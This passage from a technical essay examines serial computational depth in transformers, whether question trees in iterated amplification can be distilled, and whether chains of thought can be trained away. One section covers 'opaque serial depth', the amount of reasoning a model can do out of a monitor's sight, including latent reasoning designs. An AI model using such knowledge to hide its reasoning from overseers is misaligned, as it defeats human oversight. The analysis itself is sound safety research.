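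Ye, Fu and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers to tell which points are connected in random networks of 20 points, and the models were almost perfect on new networks of the same kind. They got almost every network wrong when it consisted of two separate chains of ten points, although no path in these networks has more than nine links. The researchers traced the failure to training examples with longer paths, which had taught the models to guess from how many links each point had. When they removed those examples, the models learned the correct method. For distillation, this suggests leaving out training questions that are too deep for the model, because they may spoil its answers to questions it could have handled.

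No general theory predicts which method a network will learn. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes it as an open question when training favours algebraic shortcuts over step-by-step or doubling methods.

### Computations with no known shortcut

Doubling doesn't work for circuit evaluation, although evaluating the gates in order is easy. A summary of the second half of the circuit would have to cover every combination of values on the wires that enter it, and 100 wires have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. A different method might exist, but every problem in P reduces to circuit evaluation, so a general shortcut for circuit evaluation would shorten every polynomial-time computation.

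Small changes to a task can determine whether its computation can be shortened. Suppose a model has a list of rules such as "if A, then B" and must decide whether one fact implies another. This is graph connectivity, which can be shortened by doubling. If rules can have two conditions, such as "if A and B, then C", the problem is as hard as circuit evaluation. Combining that rule with "if C and D, then E" gives "if A, B and D, then E", so the combined rules gain conditions as the chain gets longer.

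In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Liu, Preechakul and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of log n. This definition is stricter than He and colleagues'. Lists of rearrangements would meet He and colleagues' definition if TC0 ≠ NC1, but they don't meet this one, because doubling solves them with a small enough depth. The hypothesis is that many important machine learning tasks, such as reasoning, decision-making and simulation, need more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. It assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial, which is widely believed but unproved.

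Their clearest example is Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton. It consists of a row of cells that are on or off, and an eight-entry table gives each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell many steps ahead is as hard as evaluating a circuit. Predicting colliding balls is just as hard, because arrangements of balls can act as logic gates.

Some long simulations can be shortened. In Rule 90, another cellular automaton with an eight-entry rule table, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its neighbours is on now. After eight steps, a cell is on if exactly one of the two cells eight places away was on at the start. The same pattern holds for 16, 32 and every other power of two, so a network can jump ahead without a table of all possible rows.

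An inherently serial computation of N steps can still take fewer than N rounds. In Rule 110, a cell's value five steps ahead depends on only 11 cells, so a table of 2,048 entries covers every case. A network with this table could simulate 1,000 steps in 200 rounds. But advancing 50 steps per round would need a table of 2¹⁰¹ entries.

The case that mathematical questions need serial computation is weaker. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues point out that solving a school problem resembles evaluating a circuit whose gates do arithmetic. But this means only that the general problem is hard to parallelize, and a typical school problem is short. They also cite experiments in which long chains of reasoning beat majority votes among shorter ones for the same number of tokens. Voting only repeats a short computation, though, so a better parallel method might exist. They acknowledge that a parallel method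 may solve most cases in practice, or give a good enough approximation.

### Which question trees flatten

A question tree can probably be computed in fewer serial steps if its model copies pass on small answers that combine easily, such as totals, maximums, votes or names to look up next. The rules for the next step also have to be available early enough. For example, an overseer might trace a chain of command through a staff list by asking who each person reports to. The list doesn't depend on the question, so a network can find everyone's boss, then everyone's boss's boss, and keep doubling the number of steps covered. If each doubling takes ten layers, a 60-layer model has time for six, which cover 64 steps instead of the six it could cover one at a time.

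The amount of information in each answer matters more than the number of calls. A copy that passes on ten yes-or-no answers can send 1,024 different messages, which is few enough to list in a table. The summaries in the book tree can carry far too much information for a table, so doubling could shorten that tree only if the relevant information in the summaries were much simpler than their text.

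Trees for debugging a program or developing a proof probably can't be flattened in general. Each new question may depend on the details of a long answer, and a later step may need several earlier results together, like the rules with two conditions. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) calls it plausible that depths generally add up when functions are composed, as in the Karchmer–Raz–Wigderson conjecture.

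Many real trees contain both kinds of step. For example, in a tree used to debug a program, finding every function that a faulty one can reach is a graph connectivity problem, which a distilled model might solve in one pass. Deciding what to test after reading a long error report may still need a separate call.

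## Counting the serial depth of real models

So far we have measured how much a model can do in sequence by counting layers, but a layer is a rough unit. One transformer layer contains several long sums and several steps that rescale its numbers, and in a new design it may be unclear where one layer ends and the next begins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind count gates instead.

The circuits can use two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function, possibly piecewise like ReLU, to a single number. A network's depth is the circuit depth of the function it computes, with the circuit's size at most polynomial in the number of weights.

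Finding the shallowest circuit for a function is usually infeasible, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the network as designed, replace each sum over n numbers with a tree of additions ⌈log₂ n⌉ levels deep, and measure the longest path from input to output.

Their smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes two levels. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one level), adds the products in pairs (two levels) and applies ReLU (one level). The output unit does the same without the ReLU. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 levels.

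The function itself needs only depth one, because a ReLU network with one input is piecewise linear and a single gate of the second kind could compute it. The 9 is the depth of the network's wiring, which is only an upper limit on the depth the function needs, in larger networks as well.

### The Gemma 3 models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight language models. The smallest model represents each token with 1,152 numbers, so adding them all up takes 11 levels. It has 26 layers. Twenty-two attend only to a window of 512 tokens, and each of these has depth 169. The other four attend to the whole context, so each has depth 181 at the maximum context length. Input and output add 48, so the total is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

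| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth at maximum context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the serial depth, and the extra depth comes mostly from having more layers.

Calculating a bound by hand can take hours, so the team also released a program that computes one from a model's code in seconds. Its bounds are about 28% higher (5,728 for the 1B model) because it misses some simplifications. For example, when a network adds a constant to the result of a long sum, the program may count an extra level, even though the constant could be one more term in the sum.

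### Depth between readable steps

These figures are for one forward pass. A chain of thought adds more passes, but a person monitoring the model can read the tokens it writes. To measure how much serial work a model can do that a monitor can't read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark certain points in the computation as readable and define opaque serial depth as the depth of the longest stretch between them. In an ordinary transformer every token is readable, so the longest stretch is a single pass at full context.

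Other designs allow much longer stretches. With L layers, T tokens and D numbers per token, the upper bounds grow as follows:

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with K hidden reasoning steps | K·L(log T + log D) |

In a recurrent network, an unreadable path can follow the running summary through the whole text. Doubling the length of a long text therefore nearly doubles the bound for the recurrent network, but adds only about one level to each sum over positions in the transformer. The model in the last row has a latent chain of thought, in which it feeds its internal values back to the first layer instead of writing tokens.

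The bound for recurrent networks can be far too high. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mamba's updates can run in parallel with only a logarithmic overhead. The updates combine in pairs, like the steps x → ax + b in the previous section, so Mamba's depth is only moderately greater than a comparable transformer's.

Sheffield and colleagues, mostly at Redwood Research, also propose a stricter rule for which outputs count as readable. Pre-training must have taught the model to produce them by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. Developers must not add new symbols or continuous values to those outputs, or retrain the model to use them to encode another kind of data. Training also must not send gradients back through the outputs.

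A chain of thought that turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as readable under this rule. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want developers to be able to calculate a model's depth before training it. As a result, a model can have a low depth even if nobody can follow its reasoning.

The choice of rule can greatly change the result. DiffusionGemma, a version of Gemma 4, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates a depth of 608,016 if these intermediate states are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The team found that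 the model did equally well on benchmarks when the numbers carried information about only the eight most likely tokens at each position, which supports the lower figure. But many of those eight tokens were hard to interpret, and Sheffield and colleagues class the model as having high depth.

The calls in a question tree pass sub-questions and answers to each other as text, so under either definition, a tree of ordinary transformer calls has the same opaque serial depth as one call. To compare the tree with a distilled model, we need the tree's full serial depth, including the readable steps.

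### One pass against a seven-level tree

Sheffield and colleagues also simplify the gates. Theirs can compute any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and context length S, the depth is then roughly

L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

Take a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The formula assumes that each attention head handles about 128 numbers and that the feed-forward sub-layer is four times as wide as the model. One layer then has these levels:

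| Part of the layer | Levels |
|---|---|
| Three sums over 8,192 numbers | 39 |
| A sum over the 128 numbers in a head | 7 |
| A sum over 131,072 positions | 17 |
| A sum over 32,768 numbers in the feed-forward sub-layer | 15 |
| Other steps | 8 |
| Total | 86 |

At 86 levels per layer, eighty layers have a serial depth of 80 × 86 = 6,880 levels. Doubling the context would add 80 levels and doubling the width would add 320, so adding four layers (344 levels) increases serial depth more than doubling the width.

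Copies of this model could form a seven-level tree in which each copy sends all its sub-questions at once. If each copy needed only one forward pass, the longest path would have a serial depth of 7 × 6,880 = 48,160. If each copy wrote 1,000 tokens, the path would have 7,000 passes and a depth of about 48 million. A distilled model that answers in one pass still has a depth of 6,880, a seventh of the first figure and a seven-thousandth of the second.

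Distillation can't close this gap, because it changes a network's weights but not its architecture. Sheffield and colleagues discuss training that folds several written reasoning steps into one pass, and note that it adds no depth to the pass. Training can change how much of the available depth the model's function needs. If all the weights were zero, the output would be constant and need no depth. Training can increase the depth the function needs, up to the limit of 6,880.

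The comparison doesn't prove that the distilled model must fail, because both numbers are upper bounds on available depth, and computing the tree's answers may require far fewer than 48,160 levels, as in the shuffle task.

Proving that a function needs great depth is also far beyond current methods. According to the 2024 paper *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds*, the strongest lower bound then known on the depth of formulas built from simple logic gates was about 3 log₂ n, a record that had stood for more than 25 years. For an input of a million bits, that is about 60 levels. Those gates handle single bits, so the units differ, but proving that some tree needs more than 6,880 levels on inputs of realistic size would require a much stronger bound than any of this kind.

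### How slowly depth grows

Developers could also narrow the gap by building deeper models, but they have done so slowly. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth across open models grows roughly as the 0.26 power of the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token), so a model with sixteen times as many active parameters is about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

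By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a serial depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, likewise report that frontier models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. At 22% growth a year, a sevenfold increase would take about ten years, and a 7,000-fold increase about 45.

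Serial depth could grow faster in looped models, which repeat layers. MBaert argues in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) that if the repetitions share stored values, the depth limit for one token may not hold for a whole output.

### Problems with the count

The figures depend heavily on the gates. Sheffield and colleagues recounted the depth of Gemma 3 1B with their own gates and got 1,954 instead of 4,490. Gemma's activations have 16 bits, so two fit into one 32-bit value, and the first level of a sum can combine four numbers instead of two. A single gate can also multiply by weights, add and apply a non-linear function. Some rescaling happens in parallel with other work. The model is the same in both counts, so a depth is meaningful only when compared with another counted in the same way. Sheffield and colleagues advise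 developers with secret architectures to report depth as a multiple of a known model's. The tree comparison is less sensitive to the choice of gates, because seven passes are seven times as deep as one with any set of gates.

Operations that take little compute can also inflate the count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales a small table of 16 numbers, and it does this calculation twice in each of its 61 layers. Each calculation has about 100 levels, so together they add about 12,200. They use no learned parameters and could hardly carry out any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Wider gates would fix this case by fitting the whole calculation into one gate, but without further rules, learned parts of a network could also fit into one gate.

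The program's counts can be misleading for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that such models are shallower than ordinary ones, because the program gave 4,096 for one example and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the example had only 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48. Engels and colleagues ran the same program on the Gemma 4 family and got the opposite ranking, with 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a larger ordinary one. The mixture-of-experts model's code sorts the tokens so that each sub-network can process its share together, then undoes the sort. The program counts the sorting toward depth, although it affects only speed.

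A model may also leave much of its depth unused. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts found that skipping layers in the second half of a model had little effect on its predictions for later tokens. Deeper models seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers instead of adding new stages.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining those it has. By one measure, this layer came about 60 to 70% of the way through most of the Qwen-2.5 models they tested, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The percentage was no higher in versions trained on long chains of thought, and no higher on contest mathematics than on everyday language tasks. If that is right, models trained on long chains of thought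 reason better because they write more steps, not because they do more in each pass. The measures are shaky, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Another measure gave one 28-layer model an effective depth of 1 on school mathematics and 24 on contest problems.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment with a different result. Models read short family stories such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." They had to name Elizabeth's relation to Michael in a single token, so they had to compute the answer in one forward pass. Each story required combining 2 to 10 relations.

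In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, plausible answers emerged a few layers earlier for the easy stories than for the hard ones. The smaller models showed little difference. The researchers also traced where information about a single relation moved through the network, and found that models generally used more layers to combine the facts in longer chains.

After Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia on the stories, the models used their depth more adaptively, most clearly when the training was not designed to preserve their general language ability. Distillation also trains a model on a particular kind of question, so how a model uses its depth before distillation may understate how much of it the model can learn to use.

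## What each round of iterated distillation adds

Iterated amplification doesn't build a deep tree and distil it all at once. The trainers distil one level, let the next overseer call the resulting model, and repeat. Let X₁ be a model that learns to match the overseer working alone. Each later model learns to match an overseer who can call the previous model:

X₁ ≈ H, and Xₙ ≈ Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ₋₁) for n ≥ 2.

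If training were perfect, X₂ would answer like an overseer who consults other overseers, and X₃ like an overseer whose helpers also consult helpers. Xₙ would give the answers of a question tree with n levels. With three sub-questions per call, a ten-level tree has 29,524 calls. The trainers never run that tree, because they need only one overseer and three calls to the latest model to produce a training target.

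Suppose the overseer asks the three sub-questions one after another, and each answer takes one pass through 60 layers. With this saving, a target takes 180 sequential layers plus the overseer's own steps in both round 2 and round 10. But in round 10, X₉ already has to fit the work of nine levels into its 60 layers, and X₁₀ has to fit ten levels into the same number.

### The round at which layers run out

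Suppose each level of a tree needs ten layers and no method can merge the levels. X₆ then uses all 60 layers. The overseer can still produce correct targets for round 7, because X₆ answers the sub-questions correctly, but no setting of the weights lets X₇ reproduce all of those targets.

More generally, let D(n) be the circuit depth of the function that the n-level tree computes. Distillation must fail on at least some questions in the first round where D(n) exceeds the network's depth. For trees that doubling can flatten, D(n) grows much more slowly than n, so distillation can continue for more rounds.

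A developer could detect this failure by measuring the training error on fresh questions. In the early rounds, the error would fall almost to zero. In some later round, it would level off well above zero, and extra layers would lower it but more data or longer training would not. The new model would get questions wrong that the overseer still answered correctly. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes a similar failure on questions that need several look-ups, where a model that is too shallow ends its internal chain of reasoning early.

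In later rounds the training error would be less informative. The targets for round 8 come from an overseer who relies on the faulty X₇, so some of them no longer match the tree's answers. X₈ might reproduce these wrong targets closely, and a developer who couldn't check the answers independently could see the low error and assume that the rounds were still adding levels.

A model can also appear to need more layers when it actually needs more training data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 model, which has twelve layers, on invented facts about 500 people. The model had to answer questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" without writing any intermediate steps. For questions with two look-ups, 20,000 training questions were enough. Three look-ups needed ten times as many, and four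 needed a hundred times as many. Accuracy on four look-ups was 6.3% with one million training questions and 100% with two million.

Anyone who had stopped at a million might have concluded that twelve layers were too few. Yao and colleagues attributed the amount of data needed mainly to the number of possible combinations of relations, which grows exponentially with the number of look-ups. Teaching the easier questions first reduced the amount but didn't stop this growth. The number of layers required also grew, in proportion to the number of look-ups.

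### Five tasks from 2018

The experiments by Christiano and colleagues covered five algorithmic tasks. In each, a program played the overseer and split the questions as follows:

| Task | Question | How the overseer splits it | Overseer decisions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is item x after k shuffles? | Ask where x is after half of them, then where that item goes in the other half | 7,000 |
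| Sequential assignments | What is x, given 64 definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z)? | Ask for y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group of linked points that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many links lead from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the path and its distance from y, then add one | 24,000 |
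| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all six-bit strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

Each question came with a context, such as the full shuffle or the full list of links. The model H′, which stood in for the overseer, never received the whole context, but it could query a program for simple facts about it, such as where a single shuffle sends x. The program always answered correctly. The model X received the whole context and had to answer without making any queries.

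X was the small transformer from the first section, with six layers for the context and three for the question. It used 512 numbers for each fact, and a small output network produced the answer, usually one or two tokens. The context layers didn't depend on the question, so X could process a context once and answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

Training ran continuously instead of in separate rounds. Problem size started at 8 and increased each time X matched at least 85% of its targets, up to 64. Ordinary supervised learning also needed this gradual increase to learn the tasks in a reasonable time.

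Amplification was modestly slower than training on correct answers, and it needed about twice as much computation per question because it also had to generate the targets. The experiment showed that targets built one level at a time can replace correct answers. It didn't test depth, because both methods would have failed on a task too deep for the model's nine layers.

Sequential assignments are not a clear exception. The task is a form of circuit evaluation, which has no known general shortcut, but in the 64-variable problems, eight variables had fixed values and each of the others combined two randomly chosen earlier variables. A random earlier variable is on average about halfway back in the list, so following one argument at a time from the last variable reaches a fixed value in about three steps on average, although the longest chain can be longer. If every definition had used the variable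 just before it, the last variable would have depended on a chain of 56 definitions.

### Permutation powering in nine layers

Permutation powering seems to need much more serial work. The overseer can answer questions about two or three shuffles by asking only the simple factual questions. Each further level doubles the range, so questions about 32 to 63 shuffles need five levels. For 63 shuffles, the full tree has 31 overseer calls and applies the shuffle 63 times in a row.

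The network could do the same job by doubling, with one context layer for each of six doublings. Each item would have its own position to store its results for every number of shuffles reached so far, because k in the question can be any value below 64.

After the sixth doubling, each position needs to store 64 six-bit results, or 384 bits, and has 512 numbers to store them in. One question layer can then find x and select the result for k. In principle, this method needs only seven of the nine layers. Christiano and colleagues didn't examine whether the trained network worked this way.

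The overseer's method of splitting questions suits this solution well, because each new level of the tree needs only one more layer. In the easy-to-hard training that Wang and colleagues analysed, the model learns at each stage exactly what the next layer of their construction computes.

A different overseer could have removed one shuffle at a time, asking where x is after k − 1 shuffles and then applying one more. Training up to 63 shuffles would have taken about 60 rounds instead of five. The final function would have been the same, and seven layers would still have been enough. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of the depth a network has absorbed.

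Success on this task doesn't show that distillation works in general, because this function is unusually easy to compute in few sequential steps. Every step applies the same shuffle, and the network can process that shuffle before the question appears in the input. A harder test would use long chains of sequential assignments, each combining two recent variables. Nobody knows a general way to merge those steps, and unless one exists, a long enough chain would need more than nine layers.

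### Errors that compound

A network with enough layers can still drift away from the tree, because each round trains on the previous model's mistakes. Let e(n) be the proportion of questions on which Xₙ disagrees with the n-level tree, and let ε be the error that each round of training adds. Suppose the overseer asks b sub-questions and the model is no less accurate on them than on other questions. At worst, every wrong sub-answer spoils a different final answer, so

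e(n) ≤ ε + b·e(n − 1), with e(1) = ε.

With b = 3 and ε = 0.1%, the bound is 0.1% after one round, then 0.4%, 1.3%, 4.0% and 12.1% after the next four. The last figure is 121 times ε, which matches the 121 calls in a five-level tree with three sub-questions per call. The bound therefore includes one chance of error for every call in the tree, even though the trainers never run most of those calls. To guarantee an error below 1% after five rounds, ε would have to be below about 1 in 12,000. With ε = 0.1%, the bound exceeds 100% after seven rounds and so no longer gives any guarantee.

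Compounding error makes the targets wrong, so a model may match them perfectly and still give wrong answers. A network that is too shallow can't match the targets even if they are all correct. More accurate training and better checks reduce compounding error, but they don't help when the network has too few layers.

The 2018 results for permutation powering fit the first pattern. At each level, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than X had been one level down, because it needed several correct answers from X. X was slightly less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The overseer caught some mistakes by returning a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent.

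Actual errors may be far below the bound. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound that doesn't require errors to be independent. In its example, a final answer is right only if all ten of its sub-answers are, and each sub-answer is right 90% of the time. The share of final answers that are right can then range from 90%, if the errors all fall on the same questions, to zero, if they all fall on different ones.

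Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, studied how such errors build up. In each round, their six-layer model labelled problems slightly harder than those it had trained on, without splitting them, then learned from its own labels. With no check on the labels, the model went from adding 16-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers, with the digits written in reverse order. The same method failed for multiplication, where the model got only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit problems right after seven rounds.

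The researchers then trained five models in parallel, kept only answers that at least four of them agreed on, and discarded answers that were suspiciously short. After 31 rounds with these checks, multiplication was almost perfect for numbers of up to nine digits. In another test, they added wrong answers to the training data for reversed addition. Training still worked if the proportion of errors stayed below a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. But the model didn't correct the individual mistakes in its training data, and its accuracy on those examples fell as training continued.

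These long runs don't show that a fixed number of layers can replace many levels of model calls, because the model wrote each sum one digit at a time. A 100-digit answer therefore took about 100 forward passes. For multiplication, the model also wrote out the intermediate sums.

### Where recent gains stop

Shin and colleagues ran experiments much closer to iterated amplification. They gave the model a way to split each problem, combined its answers to the parts, and trained it to solve the whole problem directly. The improved model then helped produce labels for harder problems.

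In one task, a small transformer learned to find routes through single rooms drawn as text. Each of twelve rounds of distillation then added a room. The model's accuracy on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms rose from 0% to 80.9%. When it trained on its own direct answers instead of combined ones, its accuracy stayed at 0% on every maze with more than one room.

Starting accuracy on single rooms made a large difference. A model that began at 99.4% reached the 80.9% figure, but one that began at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. We would expect a gap like this if errors compound.

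The stronger model also solved only 47.0% of 13-room mazes, even though fewer than 5% of its labels for them were wrong. When the researchers instead called the initial model once for each room, it solved 76.5%. The stronger model's gap between label quality and performance probably had a cause other than a shortage of layers, though such a shortage would also produce one. The model wrote its route one move at a time, so it got more passes on longer mazes, and 13-room mazes appeared only in the final round of training.

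Shin and colleagues also trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on questions that need two to four facts, such as the year in which the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died. The answers are names or short phrases, so this task comes closer to testing one pass. The percentages of correct answers for the smallest and largest models were:

| Model and number of steps | Direct answer before the rounds | Separate calls before the rounds | Direct answer after three rounds |
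|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, two steps | 22.4 | 50.5 | 33.8 |
| 2B, four steps | 21.4 | 36.8 | 30.4 |
| 9B, two steps | 43.1 | 63.4 | 59.2 |
| 9B, four steps | 38.3 | 43.9 | 51.5 |

On two-step questions, training closed about 80% of the larger model's gap between direct answers and separate calls, and about 40% of the smaller model's. The larger model also had better labels (65% were correct in the first round, compared with 45% for the smaller model), so depth may not explain the difference.

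On four-step questions, the larger model did better after training than it had with separate calls. Separate calls can fail at any of the four steps, and the trained model may have avoided some of those errors, but it may also have skipped steps. Even before the distillation rounds, its direct answers were almost as accurate on four-step questions as on two-step ones, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how much serial work a question needs.

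Gains can also stop because the training examples are incomplete. In a third task, the model learned to join text-processing commands into longer programs. After three rounds, it got 88% of test programs right when all their commands had appeared in the training programs, but only 46% when none had, although it had learned every command individually.

Experiments with debate also show smaller gains after the first round. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the trainers then fine-tune the model on the results. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), most of the improvement came in the first of three rounds. One model's majority-vote accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose only from 55.0% after the first round to 57.4% after the third. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) reports that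 training a single model repeatedly on its debate answers often leads to a plateau, and that these answers tend to be similar in style and method. The debaters write out their arguments, so a plateau here isn't good evidence of a limit on one forward pass.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) compares a trained model with many attempts by the original one. The task uses a small language for transforming strings, and a program checks every answer exactly. The trained model's accuracy rose from round to round, but the gains didn't accelerate. With enough attempts, the original model overtook the trained one in every run. In that experiment, training mostly made it easier to find solutions the original model could already reach with many attempts.

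None of these experiments combines many rounds and short answers with a task known to need more depth at every level. They show that inaccurate labels and gaps in the training data can stop progress early, but they don't identify the round at which the task needs more layers than the network has.

### What a distilled model might compute instead

In online discussions of iterated amplification, participants agreed that the distilled model after n rounds should be able to do what an n-level tree can do, even if nothing inside it looks like a tree. They assumed an arbitrarily capable learning system, which a network with a fixed number of layers is not.

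Shin and colleagues' addition task shows that a model can learn something more general than its decomposition rule. The rule splits two long numbers into blocks, adds each pair of blocks, and joins the results. It fails whenever a digit has to carry from one block to the next, so the researchers removed those sums from the training data. After eight rounds, the model was right on 93.7% of sums with 8 to 23 digits, including many with such carries. The initial model got 23.2% right when it applied the rule at test time.

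One critic in the online discussions gave the example of predicting a molecule's property. A large enough tree could simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, but the steps of that simulation might be much harder for a model to learn than the property itself. A supporter replied that the model doesn't have to learn the simulation, only whatever structure lets it predict the answer. The supporter conceded that if trainers distilled between levels, many branches would get stuck because the model couldn't learn to handle them, even though the full exponential tree would solve the problem easily. If the model found an opaque shortcut that worked, developers would need a separate argument that it was safe.

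Critics doubt that a suitable structure exists for every tree. *Towards a theory of model distillation* makes the related argument that we shouldn't expect to distil arbitrary neural networks into simpler models, so success must depend on some structure in the original. The paper also proves that if every original model of a given kind has a perfect match among the simpler models, a number of examples proportional to log(1/δ)/ε is enough to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ, however complicated the models are. But the theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to find the match.

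The supporters' answer applies to trees that have a simpler equivalent. It doesn't apply to a tree whose answers need more depth than the network has, because D(n) is the minimum depth over all methods of computing those answers, including shortcuts that don't resemble the tree.

Another objection is that what the model learns in one round may not help the overseer in the next. Suppose the task is to find a string of bits that fits a clue, and the model has learned that the first bit usually depends on the clue in a simple way. To search for a string one bit longer, the overseer asks the model to try all strings that start with 0, then all that start with 1. The overseer can't see the model's shortcut, so neither search gets faster.

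One proposed fix is to add another kind of sub-question, which asks how likely a given half is to contain a solution. The model can learn to answer it, and the overseer can then search the more promising half first, much as game-playing programs decide which moves to explore. This saves time on average, though not in the worst case. It works only for shortcuts that help answer that question. If the model has learned a procedure that produces good guesses, the overseer needs another way to ask for them, or the model has to apply the procedure to longer strings by itself.

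## Whether written reasoning steps can be trained away

The simplest slow system to distil is a single model that writes a chain of thought. It has no branches and no overseer, and its serial depth is easy to count because each token takes one forward pass. Distillation here means training the same model to answer without writing the chain.

### What the steps add in theory

A transformer can evaluate a circuit of 1,000 gates by writing 1,000 tokens, one per gate, if the gates are listed so that each comes after the gates it depends on. In each pass, attention fetches the gate's inputs from the text and the feed-forward sub-layer computes its output. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* is based on this idea, which works for circuits of any depth.

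Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the benefit depends on the chain's length for an input of n tokens:

| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Nothing outside L |
| Proportional to n | Any finite automaton, including one that tracks rearrangements of five objects |
| Proportional to n² | Whether a path of one-way links leads from one point to another |
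| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

They found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic chain helps, and their later work, described above, lowers that row's entry from L to TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that with no limit on chain length, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer.

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape and moves one square at a time. The transformer writes one token per step, recording the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find the symbol on the current square, it has to look up the machine's last visit there. Attention computes averages, so it gives the machine's position only as a fraction, the square's number divided by the number of steps taken. Square 3 appears as 3/10 after ten steps and as 3/14 after fourteen.

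The model can also compute 1/10 and 1/14. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/14, 1/14) point in the same direction as (3, 1), so layer normalisation, a standard part of a transformer, makes them identical by rescaling them to the same length. Attention can then match the two visits to square 3. The proof assumes idealised attention and a slightly more flexible form of normalisation than usual.

However long a chain of thought is, a sufficiently longer one can solve more problems. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that chains of length n^1.1 can solve problems that chains of length n can't, and that the same holds for any exponent above 1. Their proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. Known results about running time already implied this for chains of length n⁹, and a padding argument lowers the exponent.

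Suppose every problem solvable in n^1.1 steps could be solved in n steps. Take a problem that needs n^1.2 steps, and add blank symbols to each input until its length is N = n^(12/11). Since n^1.2 equals N^1.1, N steps are enough for the padded problem by assumption. N is less than n^1.1, and the model can write the blanks itself, so about n^1.1 steps are enough for the original problem. Repeating the argument extends this to n^1.3, n^1.4 and eventually n⁹, which contradicts the known separation.

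The theorem applies only to chains at least as long as the input, so we can't use it to determine what a model loses when its chain is removed entirely.

### One long chain or many short ones

A developer could run many short reasoning chains in parallel and take a majority vote instead of running one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares these approaches on a connectivity task. The model receives two separate networks of the same shape, along with a starting point and two candidate points, and has to say which candidate is in the same network as the starting point.

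One chain of polynomial length solves this task. If TC0 does not contain L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than guessing. The chains and the vote together form another constant-depth circuit, so adding more chains increases its width but not its depth.

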